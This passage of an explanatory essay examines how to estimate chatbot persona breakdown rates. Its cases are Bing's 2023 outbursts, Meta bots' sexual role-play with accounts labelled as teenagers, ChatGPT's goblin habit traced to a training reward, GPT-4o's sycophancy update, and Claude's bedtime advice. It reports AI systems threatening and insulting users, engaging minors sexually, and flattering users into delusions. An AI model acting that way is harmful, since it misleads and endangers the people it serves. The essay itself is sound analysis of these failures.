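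Publishing the whole conversation made this sort of criticism possible. An Associated Press reporter also had a long conversation with the chatbot, which compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. *AI #1* points out that the Associated Press described its conversation, while the *Times* printed the transcript. Readers therefore can't judge as easily how the Associated Press reporter drew out those replies.

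Retellings soon mixed up the cases. *AI #1* quotes Bloomberg as writing that the chatbot had told Roose of a shadow self called Venom. Venom came from a different conversation, in which the writer of the blog Stratechery asked the chatbot to imagine an AI that was its opposite.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the preview's first seven days, reported that feedback on answers was mostly positive, with 71% getting a thumbs up. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't match its "designed tone". Microsoft said the likely causes were that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes imitates the user's tone. The company added that this took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into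 it".

That reassurance would be true even if 1% of a million testers, or 10,000 people, had run into the problem. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist interviewed by the Associated Press, called it disingenuous to suggest that Bing's failures were just a matter of tone.

Roose's conversation fits Microsoft's explanation. His question about the shadow self was his fifteenth message, which is where Microsoft said the trouble started. But it was also the first message that asked the chatbot to reveal a dark side, so the transcript doesn't show how much was due to the length of the conversation and how much to the question. A simple test would have been to ask about the shadow self at the start of a new session.

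Session length doesn't explain several of the early screenshots well. One user asked for a translation of a Russian text. The chatbot located the original, refused to translate it, protested that it wasn't violent or psychotic, and asked why the user was hurting its feelings. The text was apparently about the chatbot, so the user may have been testing it, but the outburst came in response to the request, not after a long conversation. The *Avatar* argument also began with a wrong answer to the opening question. *AI #1* doesn't record how many questions preceded most of the replies it collects, so the share that came from short exchanges is unknown. But at least some of them did, so session length can't have been the whole problem.

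Web search is another possible cause, because the chatbot could look things up during a conversation and use the results in its reply. In a comment that *AI #1* reproduces, the writer Gwern suggested that Microsoft had hurriedly adapted a powerful new OpenAI model, with little of the training that kept ChatGPT polite, and that unpredictable search results made the problem worse. This was informed speculation, but it would explain how the chatbot could become hostile within a message or two, once a search returned something about it. The Associated Press conversation involved complaints about past news coverage, and in another exchange the chatbot called an article about itself a hoax.

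If Gwern was right, the famous cases were not independent, because each article about the chatbot's hostility gave it more material to be hostile about. In mid-February, a user who asked about the previous week's headlines could have got an outburst that would not have happened before those articles were published.

### The limits on conversation length

On 17 February, the day after the *Times* published Roose's transcript, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. In a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft defined a turn as one question from the user and one reply from Bing. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the limits to the exchanges that researchers and journalists had published.

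Under this limit, Roose would have had to stop after asking to see the rules. He could still have started a new conversation by asking about the shadow self, so the limit prevented gradual escalation but not direct provocation. *AI #1* suggests that saving money was also a motive for the daily limit. If so, the daily limit is weaker evidence of how seriously Microsoft took the problem.

Microsoft relaxed the limits within days. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the company's announcement of six turns per conversation and 60 a day. While the six-turn limit applied, Microsoft announced that it had also changed some behaviours that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". No conversation could reach 15 questions under that limit, so short conversations evidently still had problems. Those problems may have been curt refusals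 caused by Microsoft's own restrictions, though, rather than the original hostility.

### What 45 million chats can tell us

Microsoft published more figures about Bing's chatbot than companies usually do after a breakdown. They look like the ingredients of a base rate:

| Figure | Date in 2023 | What it counts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% thumbs up | Mid-February | Ratings of answers | Concerns whether answers were good, and only people who rated them |
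| About 1% had 50 or more messages | 17 February | Conversations | Comes from before the limit on length |
| More than 45 million "chats" | 8 March | Probably single turns | Mostly from after the limit |
| Roughly three chats per session | 8 March | Turns per conversation | The limit held the average down |
| Over half a billion "chats" | 8 May | Probably single turns | Mostly from long after the famous cases |

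The first problem is what Microsoft meant by "chat". Thurrott's *Microsoft Says Bing Has Now Crossed 100 Million Daily Active Users* quotes the company as counting more than 45 million chats since the preview began, at roughly three per session, so a chat must be smaller than a session. Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) supports this by quoting the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi, who announced "10 chats per session" when the company raised the limit to ten turns. On that reading, 45 million chats were about 15 million conversations. Even this may be too high, since Microsoft had for a time counted some ordinary searches towards users' daily chat totals and may have included them in the 45 million.

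The 45 million chats cover the thirty days up to 8 March, but no conversation could reach 50 messages after 17 February, so very long conversations were possible only in about the first ten days. If people had used the chatbot evenly throughout the month, those ten days would have contained about 5 million of the 15 million conversations. About 50,000 of those, or 1%, would have been very long.

The true number was probably lower. Microsoft was still admitting people from the waiting list, so the early days probably had less traffic. Conversations were presumably also longer before the limit, so the same number of chats made up fewer conversations. If a tenth of the chats came before the limit and conversations then averaged five turns, there were about 9,000 very long conversations.

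So Roose's conversation was probably one of several thousand to a few tens of thousands of very long ones. Three writers (Roose, the Associated Press reporter and Stratechery's author) are known to have had long conversations that went wrong. If each exceeded 50 messages, the breakdown rate in such conversations was at least 1 in 3,000 on the lower estimate of their number and at least about 1 in 17,000 on the higher one. The rate could also have been close to 100%, because nobody outside Microsoft knows what happened in the other conversations.

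The 1% figure also understates the share of conversations at risk, by an unknown amount. Microsoft said the trouble started at 15 questions, but 50 messages are 25 turns if it counted questions and replies separately, or 50 if it counted only the user's messages.

Reporters also misstated how many people used the chatbot. MediaPost's *15% Of Bing AI Chatbot Sessions Intended To Generate New Content* reported that it had more than 100 million daily users. That figure was for all of Bing, and most Bing users had no access to the chatbot. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's Bing reaches 100 million daily active users* (2023) said the preview had several million participants, but Mehdi's own words, as Thurrott quotes them, were "million+". A breakdown rate based on the 100 million figure would make the chatbot look far more reliable than the evidence supports.

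The total number of chats also grew quickly, passing half a billion by 8 May, according to Microsoft Advertising's *A new solution to monetize AI-powered chat experiences* (2023). That was about eleven times the total two months earlier. Dividing February's famous cases by May's total instead of March's would make the rate look about eleven times lower, although nearly all the added chats took place after Microsoft had changed the product.

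Users seem to have changed as well. By September 2023 the limit was 30 turns, and Search Engine Roundtable quotes Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin as saying that nobody reached it, "like, seriously". The remark was offhand, and "nobody" may have meant very few, but in February about one conversation in 100 had at least 25 turns. Probably the first testers were exploring a novelty, while later users mostly wanted an answer. If so, even an exact breakdown rate from the first ten days would be a poor guide to ordinary use six months later.

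### Posing as teenagers

Roose had one conversation and published it. Journalists can also plan and run many conversations, as the *Wall Street Journal* did with Meta's chatbots for a story in April 2025. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, the testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 and had hundreds of conversations. The chatbots included Meta's own assistant, user-created characters, and characters with the licensed voices of celebrities such as Judi Dench and John Cena. Engadget's *Meta's AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* reports that the chatbots took part in sexual role-play with accounts labelled as underage, and sometimes steered the conversation towards it.

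These replies were clearly out of character for the celebrity voices, because Meta had assured the actors that nobody would use their voices for sexually explicit conversations, according to TechSpot, which cites the *Journal*'s sources. Meta's intentions for the other chatbots are less clear. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors From Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* repeats the *Journal*'s finding that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had pushed for looser restrictions to make the chatbots more engaging. The company had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

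Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use its chatbots, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. A spokesman said the use was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta also supplied a figure, which few companies do. People of Color in Tech (2025) reports Meta's estimate that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that Meta AI and AI Studio, its platform for user-made characters, gave to users under 18 over 30 days. EMARKETER gives the same figure. Both got it from Meta's reply to the *Journal*, so their agreement confirms only what Meta claimed.

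If the number is right, the spokesman was wrong to use the word "hypothetical". Such responses were rare, at one in 5,000, but they did go to accounts that Meta itself classed as belonging to minors. Some of those accounts may have been the *Journal*'s, but a few hundred test conversations would barely affect the figure on platforms of that size.

Meta's estimate leaves out facts needed to work out how many teenagers were affected. Suppose a million teenagers got 100 responses each in a month. At 0.02%, 20,000 of those 100 million responses would be sexual. If each went to a different person, 20,000 teenagers, or 2%, received one. But role-play tends to produce one such response after another. If the responses came in runs of 20, they went to 1,000 teenagers, or 0.1%, each of whom had a whole sexual conversation with the chatbot. The same percentage could therefore describe a fairly common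 brief lapse or a much rarer but more serious one.

The number could also be too high or too low. It would overstate role-play if factual answers about contraception counted as sexual content, and it would leave out any 14-year-old who had registered as an adult.

The *Journal*'s tests can't supply the missing rate either, because reporters chose what to type. They can show whether a safeguard holds against a certain kind of user. Testers can also count every attempt, which people who post screenshots seldom do. Meta's objection would be stronger if the tests had needed a technical trick that no teenager would think of, but a curious 14-year-old might well press a chatbot much as the reporters did.

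Other documents soon repeated the results. In May, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published a letter to Meta citing "recent reporting" that the vast majority of user-made companions engaged in sexual scenarios with adults. The letter adds no observations of its own on this point, so counting the newspaper, the letter and the trade press as separate sources would mean counting one set of conversations several times.

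### What reporters and companies have to gain

A reporter who gets only polite answers from a chatbot in two hours has no story. Many journalists tried Bing in February 2023, and the public mainly read about the conversations that went wrong. The Verge, for instance, published one in which the chatbot claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, and *AI #1* says the user had clearly primed the chatbot. As with screenshots, each article can be accurate and the collection still misleading. Reporters could partly correct for this by stating how many conversations they had and how many were unremarkable.

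Companies also select what to publish, and they have more data to select from than journalists do. Microsoft could have searched its records for hostile replies and published how many conversations contained one. Instead it published figures on thumbs up, total chats and the share of very long conversations, none of which measure how common hostile replies were. Meta did publish a rate, but not the number of users it was based on. A company that has the full data and releases only one favourable percentage deserves at least as much suspicion as a newspaper that publishes an alarming transcript.

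After the stories appeared, Microsoft restricted every user's conversations, although it said most people wouldn't encounter the problem. Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main assistant for sexual role-play, while describing that use as hypothetical. Both companies evidently thought the faults were real enough to justify changing their products, and Microsoft's change made its chatbot noticeably less useful for research. Neither change proves that breakdowns were common, because a company may fix a rare fault to end bad publicity.

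Journalists also found things that no user could have posted in a screenshot. The *Journal* learned from people who knew Meta's operations what the company had promised the actor behind a celebrity chatbot, and that somebody inside the company had argued over how strict the rules should be. A separate Reuters investigation, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*, found that Meta's written standards permitted a chatbot to comment on a child's attractiveness. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the company was revising the document and that such conversations should never have been allowed.

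The document that Reuters found also changes how one should classify the conversations, because a chatbot that wrote such a thing to a child could have been doing what Meta's rules allowed. Most people who saw only a screenshot would assume that the chatbot had escaped its developer's control.

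## Breakdowns that go unreported

Sexual replies to teenagers are alarming enough for a newspaper to run hundreds of test conversations looking for them, but hardly any newspaper would do the same for a chatbot that had become a little too friendly. The public record can therefore leave out mild departures from persona, which may be far more common, and make the typical breakdown look extreme.

Many of these departures are too slight to count as persona breakdowns in a single message, because one flattering reply isn't clearly out of character. But if a developer wanted a candid chatbot and it flatters everyone, the developer didn't get the persona it intended.

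### Why users keep quiet

The simplest reason a breakdown goes unreported is that the user doesn't notice it. Persona drift is as easy to miss as a change in how often a chatbot uses an odd word. Suppose a chatbot uses such a word in one reply in 10,000, and an update raises this to three in 10,000. Someone who reads ten replies a day would go from seeing the word about once every three years to about once a year. Nobody could tell from their own conversations that the rate had tripled.

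Other users notice a breakdown and like it. If Marta's recipe assistant had called her a gifted teacher instead of calling itself the Warden, she would probably have smiled and kept baking. If the app had then asked her to rate the reply, she might have given it a thumbs up, and the departure would have counted as an improvement in the developer's figures.

Some users keep their conversations private out of shame, because a screenshot with enough context to be convincing also shows what they wrote. Someone who has asked a chatbot every night for a month whether her ex-husband still loves her would have to publish those questions along with the strange answers. A persona has the most room to drift in long, personal conversations, which are also the ones people least want to show to strangers.

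Finally, when a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot, users can usually compare the new replies only with their memory of the old ones, and new users have no old replies to remember. After a 2025 update to ChatGPT, a user asked in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* when people would get "an actual understanding of the day-to-day difference in the model".

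A software bug at Anthropic illustrates the problem, although it affected memory, not persona. From 26 March to 10 April 2026, the bug kept clearing Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. The company wrote that this made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". Someone who first tried Claude in those two weeks could easily have assumed it always behaved that way.

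All four reasons lower r, the reporting probability in K = N × p × r, and they lower it most for departures that are pleasant, gradual or private.

### ChatGPT's goblins

ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors is mild but unusually well documented, because OpenAI investigated it and published figures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the habit began.

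After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The users had complained about the general tone, so OpenAI might not have checked for these words without the researcher's request.

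A 175% rise means the word became 2.75 times as common, close to the hypothetical tripling above. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies that contained the word, so the base rate can't be calculated from this figure. OpenAI writes that the level didn't look especially alarming at the time.

The goblins became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, a few months later. OpenAI looked again and found most of them in one place. ChatGPT let users choose a style for its replies, and one option, "Nerdy", told the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". This setting produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses shows how unevenly the word was spread:

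Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other settings: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.342

Nerdy compared with the rest: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

The word "goblin" was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that it appeared 1,000 times in a million responses. There would have been about one use for every 37 Nerdy responses and one for every 2,900 others, and the ratio would be the same for any total. Most users had never chosen Nerdy, so they had little chance of noticing a pattern.

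OpenAI traced the habit to training. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rewards some of a model's answers more than others, and training makes the well-rewarded kind more likely. OpenAI had created one such reward to encourage the playful Nerdy style, without knowing that it also favored mentions of goblins. The parts of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI published don't mention creatures. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

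The reward applied only when the model was being trained in the Nerdy style, yet during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for further training, and those examples made the model more likely to mention goblins. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

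The comparison of answers to the same task is good evidence that the reward favoured mentions of creatures. The evidence that the habit then spread from the Nerdy style to the others is less direct. Something else could have raised creature mentions in all of them, and OpenAI says only that its findings suggest a spread. The spread was also uneven among actual users. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* shows that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy style, 737.3% under Quirky and 452.9% under Cynical, but barely changed under Professional and Efficient. Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, mistakenly gives the nearly 40-fold rise under Nerdy as the figure for ChatGPT as a whole.

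OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI then added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist, told Northeastern Global News that companies have little influence over a training run once it starts and may discover an unwanted habit only months later.

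### How the public heard about the goblins

OpenAI publicly explained the problem on 29 April, about five months after its first check in November. Some users noticed the creatures in the meantime, but the story became widely known because OpenAI tried to suppress them.

OpenAI had published the code of a version of Codex on GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that one file contained what looked like the complete hidden instructions for GPT-5.5, including the ban on talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Models Ordered To Never Talk About 'Goblins'* adds that the ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words. According to Kerns, a Reddit post drew attention to it that week. *Wired* covered it on Tuesday 28 April, and PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* presents OpenAI's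 explanation as a response to the speculation that followed.

Once people knew to look for the word "goblin", they found many uses of it. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his chat logs and posted results showing that an agent running on GPT-5.5 had used the word several times in one day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction. Another OpenAI engineer apologised to a user and said he thought the company had already fixed the problem, according to Exame's *OpenAI se mobiliza para conter interesse espontâneo do ChatGPT por goblins* (2026). Arena, a leaderboard where people compare the replies of two anonymous models, independently found that GPT-5.5 used such words more often, according to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*. Arena gave the model no instruction against them.

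Roth's logs existed before the story broke, but he apparently had no reason to search them until the instruction drew attention to goblins. Other users had noticed the model mentioning goblins and enjoyed it. NDTV quotes one who found it "hilarious" that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. If OpenAI had kept the file private, the habit might have been mentioned only in a few scattered posts.

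The publicity also made later evidence less reliable. Exame reports that users began to provoke the model with questions about goblins, so screenshots taken after 28 April mix unprompted mentions of goblins with ones that users elicited. Someone who counted posts by date would see a sudden surge in the week OpenAI explained the problem, about five months after its staff first measured it.

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to measure, because OpenAI could search for the word. OpenAI would have had no such word to count if ChatGPT had become slightly more condescending.

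### Claude's bedtime advice

Anthropic's Claude developed a habit of urging users to rest, which is harder to recognise as a fault. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of people on Reddit had described the habit, in posts going back months. Claude told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another complained that it often told them to go to bed at about 8:30 in the morning. An article on longform.social dates the habit to March 2026 or earlier, roughly two months before *Fortune* published Quiroz-Gutierrez's story on 14 May.

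Anthropic did not immediately answer *Fortune*'s questions. The best evidence of its view is a post on X by Sam McAllister, a member of its staff, who called the behaviour a "Bit of a character tic" and wrote, "We're aware of this and hoping to fix it in future models." His post confirms that the behaviour was real and that at least one person at Anthropic considered it unintended. He did not say how often it happened or what caused it. According to *Fortune*'s headline, nobody, including Anthropic, seems to fully understand the habit. That may be true, but McAllister isn't quoted as saying so.

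His mention of a plan to fix the habit in future models hints that it came from training, since a developer can change a current model's hidden instructions within hours. This counts a little against a theory from Leo Derikiants, the head of a small AI laboratory, that Claude's hidden instructions encouraged the advice. Derikiants also suggested that Claude might turn to phrases like "good night" when a conversation approaches the limit on how much text the model can take into account. If so, the advice should cluster near the end of very long conversations, which Anthropic could check. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, thought Claude was repeating what people in its training texts say in similar situations.

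If Claude suggests sleep once to a user who is working at two in the morning, the user has no reason to think anything has gone wrong, because a considerate assistant might well do the same. Users can recognize the habit only from repetition, bad timing or other people's complaints, and some who noticed it called it "thoughtful". The hundreds of posts about it are therefore weak evidence of how often it happened, and neither Anthropic nor McAllister published a rate. The rate would also be harder to measure than for goblins, because Claude phrased the advice in many ways and some of it was presumably appropriate.

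### Five days of flattery

Users noticed a change in ChatGPT's manner much sooner in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. The new version was more sycophantic, a clear departure from the intended persona, since OpenAI's guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. OpenAI published two accounts within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the change to too much reliance on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described how the update got through testing.

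The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. Before launch, the company had these results:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
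| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| A/B test, which compares versions on real users | The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

The safety tests that could stop a launch focused mainly on harm that malicious users might cause by provoking a chatbot to misbehave, so a chatbot that was too nice to ordinary users could pass them all.

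OpenAI launched the update because users responded positively, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its expert testers. The ratings may have accurately reflected that users preferred the flattering replies, at least for the first few days, but what users liked was probably part of the fault.

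The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use, including users' feedback, and by Sunday the company saw clearly that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night it changed the hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users recognised the change on their own.

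The flattery may have been growing for longer than the five days, though. In a post quoted in Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". If he meant this literally, an earlier update had already made ChatGPT too flattering, and OpenAI had left it in place. OpenAI's two accounts cover only the last update.

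The contrast with the goblins is probably due to how suddenly and widely the change arrived. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, the update changed its default manner within two days, and people could compare its replies with those from the week before. Flattery also seemed more dangerous than the goblins, since OpenAI said the update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. If OpenAI had introduced the same change in twenty small steps over a year, each step might have passed its A/B test, and users would have had no sudden change to complain about.

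After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a launch, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Half a year later, its staff measured the first rise in use of the word "goblin" and did not find it alarming. That was a reasonable judgement about a harmless word, but it left the cause in the training process for several more months.

### Delusions that users recognise later

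Flattery can do the most damage when users believe it, and those users have no reason to report it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* opens with Micky Small, 54, one of several ChatGPT users in the report who describe AI delusions. In April 2025, she went to the beach for a sunset date with a fellow Los Angeles writer called Aven, who never came. The report is dated 4 June 2026, more than a year later. ChatGPT's role in her belief is alleged, and her account alone can't establish it.

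The delusions that become public are probably the ones that involve a testable claim or end badly enough for relatives to intervene. A story about a date at the beach could visibly fail because the date had a time and a place. Allan Brooks's false theory of mathematics could also fail, because experts could check it. But a person whom a chatbot has convinced of a secret spiritual mission may never encounter anything that disproves it.

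Readers of a transcript can't always tell where the conversation went wrong. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a 14-year-old who had a relationship with a character on the companion service Character.AI for several months before he died by suicide. The researchers point out that such a conversation can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold. They classify the case as one of over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design, but their method records associations and doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death.

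Lawsuits tend to appear later still. First, the user has to stop believing the chatbot, or a relative has to find the conversations. Somebody must then decide that the company is to blame and persuade a lawyer to take the case. The complaint contains one side's allegations, and it can quote the worst replies from thousands of pages without showing the rest. Until a court has tested those allegations, they are limited evidence of what the chatbot did.

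The delay also distorts rates. Suppose that use of a chatbot triples every year, a constant share of conversations leads to a lawsuit, and each lawsuit comes a year after the conversation. This year's lawsuits then come from last year's conversations, which were a third as many as this year's. Dividing this year's lawsuits by this year's conversations would therefore give a third of the true rate. The delay can also make a developer's current product look worse than it is, because lawsuits can keep arriving after the developer has withdrawn the model responsible.

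### What doctors and patients don't report

Medical researchers have measured how much voluntary reporting can miss. After a drug goes on sale, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with the side effects researchers found through intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of the side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

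At the median, six in every 100 side effects reached the reporting system, so the true number was about 17 times the number of reports. It was between five and six times the number of reports when 82% of side effects went unreported, and 50 times when 98% did. Even with dozens of studies, someone who had only the reports from a new drug couldn't estimate the true number with much confidence.

Serious side effects often went unreported too. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach. Only 4% of the episodes had been reported to the national programme.

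Patients who don't report drug side effects have some of the same reasons as chatbot users who don't report breakdowns. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. The most common reason was ignorance, which included not recognising a side effect and not knowing that patients could report one. The share of patients who gave such reasons ranged from 10.8% to 72.6%. Others thought that only safe drugs reach the market, didn't want to make the effort, or saw no point in reporting an effect that had passed or that they had expected. In the three studies that found a link between education and reporting, more educated patients were more likely to report. Shame was not among the main reasons, but it may matter more for chatbot users, because posting a screenshot on Reddit is more public than sending a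 form to a regulator.

The 94% underreporting rate from the drug studies can't be assumed to hold for persona breakdowns. Those studies checked reports against an independent count of side effects, and outsiders have no such count for chatbot breakdowns. Doctors also mostly agree on what a rash is, while people disagree about whether a reply is too flattering. Side effects are usually unpleasant, so patients have some reason to complain. Users have no such reason to report a pleasant departure from persona, which suggests that the probability of a report could be far below 6%. The probability could be much higher for a bizarre threat, because users can take a screenshot in seconds and may get thousands of likes for posting it.

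Developers can also find unreported problems more easily than drug companies can. A drug company can't observe most of the people who take its pills, but OpenAI could search ChatGPT's responses for mentions of goblins, including those that users had enjoyed, ignored or never noticed.

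## Measuring persona in ordinary conversations

Most persona breakdowns have no word like "goblin" to search for. To measure how often they happen, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations, a definition of breakdown fixed before they look at the sample, and a detection method with measured error rates. They could then estimate the base rate without knowing the reporting probability.

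### What a clean sample rules out

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, including the uneventful ones. Researchers have to define a persona breakdown before they read the replies, because afterwards they could widen or narrow the definition. If Marta's recipe assistant had turned curt instead of calling itself the Warden, a researcher hoping for a low rate could decide afterwards that curtness doesn't count. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) handles a similar problem by calculating a separate failure rate for each definition of failure, which shows readers how much the rate depends on the definition.

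Finding no breakdown in 3,000 random conversations puts the rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. To see why, suppose that the true rate is p and that breakdowns occur independently. The chance of n clean conversations in a row is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, the chance of seeing no breakdowns is about 5%. At any higher rate, readers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one, so they can rule those rates out. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n after n conversations without a breakdown. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

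For a chatbot with three billion conversations a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean three million breakdowns a month. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take three million conversations with no breakdowns found. The rule also assumes that readers notice every breakdown. If they miss half, 3,000 conversations provide only as much evidence as 1,500 would if they missed none, and the limit rises to 1 in 500.

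A sample can also miss whole kinds of breakdown. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares the developer to someone recording animals in the wild who wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet on the list. A long-established estimate of that chance divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If 3,000 conversations included one Warden, one declaration of love and five bouts of self-pity, two kinds would have appeared exactly once, so the chance of a new kind in the next conversation would be about 2 in 3,000. The paper develops upper limits that stay valid no matter when the developer stops testing. Without that property, a developer could keep testing until the numbers happened to look good.

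### When most alarms are false

Nobody can read three million conversations, so developers use a language model to flag the suspicious ones. Suppose that a chatbot breaks down in 1 conversation in 10,000. The detector flags 90% of the breakdowns, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
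|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All conversations | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct. The detector has a low error rate on each kind of conversation, but ordinary conversations are so much more common that false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Using the share of flagged conversations as the base rate would give about 1 in 100, which is a hundred times too high.

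If the researchers know the detector's error rates, they can correct for them:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the exact figures, this gives 1 in 10,000 again. But if the researchers believe the false-positive rate is 0.99% when it is really 1%, they get about 1 in 4,700, and if they believe it is 1.01%, they get a negative number. They would have to check the detector on roughly a million conversations to know its false-positive rate that precisely.

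Checking the alarms takes less work. People could read all 10,089, or a second detector could sort them first. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would keep 81 of the real breakdowns and about 100 of the false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two language models with similar training will probably make some of the same mistakes. Somebody also has to read a sample of the conversations that neither model flagged to estimate how many breakdowns both missed.

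### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains some of the best-known prevalence figures for any chatbot, including the one behind the self-harm estimates discussed earlier. It estimates what percentage of users and messages showed signs of distress or attachment, and how much an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. Platformer converted the user percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

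| Subject | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Fall in substandard replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | About 80% |

The first three columns of numbers describe what users wrote, so they measure ChatGPT's exposure to difficult conversations, not how it behaved in them. The figures also depend heavily on whether users or messages are counted. The share of users with possible psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages, because one person sends many messages in a week and most of them may be unremarkable. In the row on suicide, the definitions also differ, since the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent while the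 figure for messages includes implicit signs.

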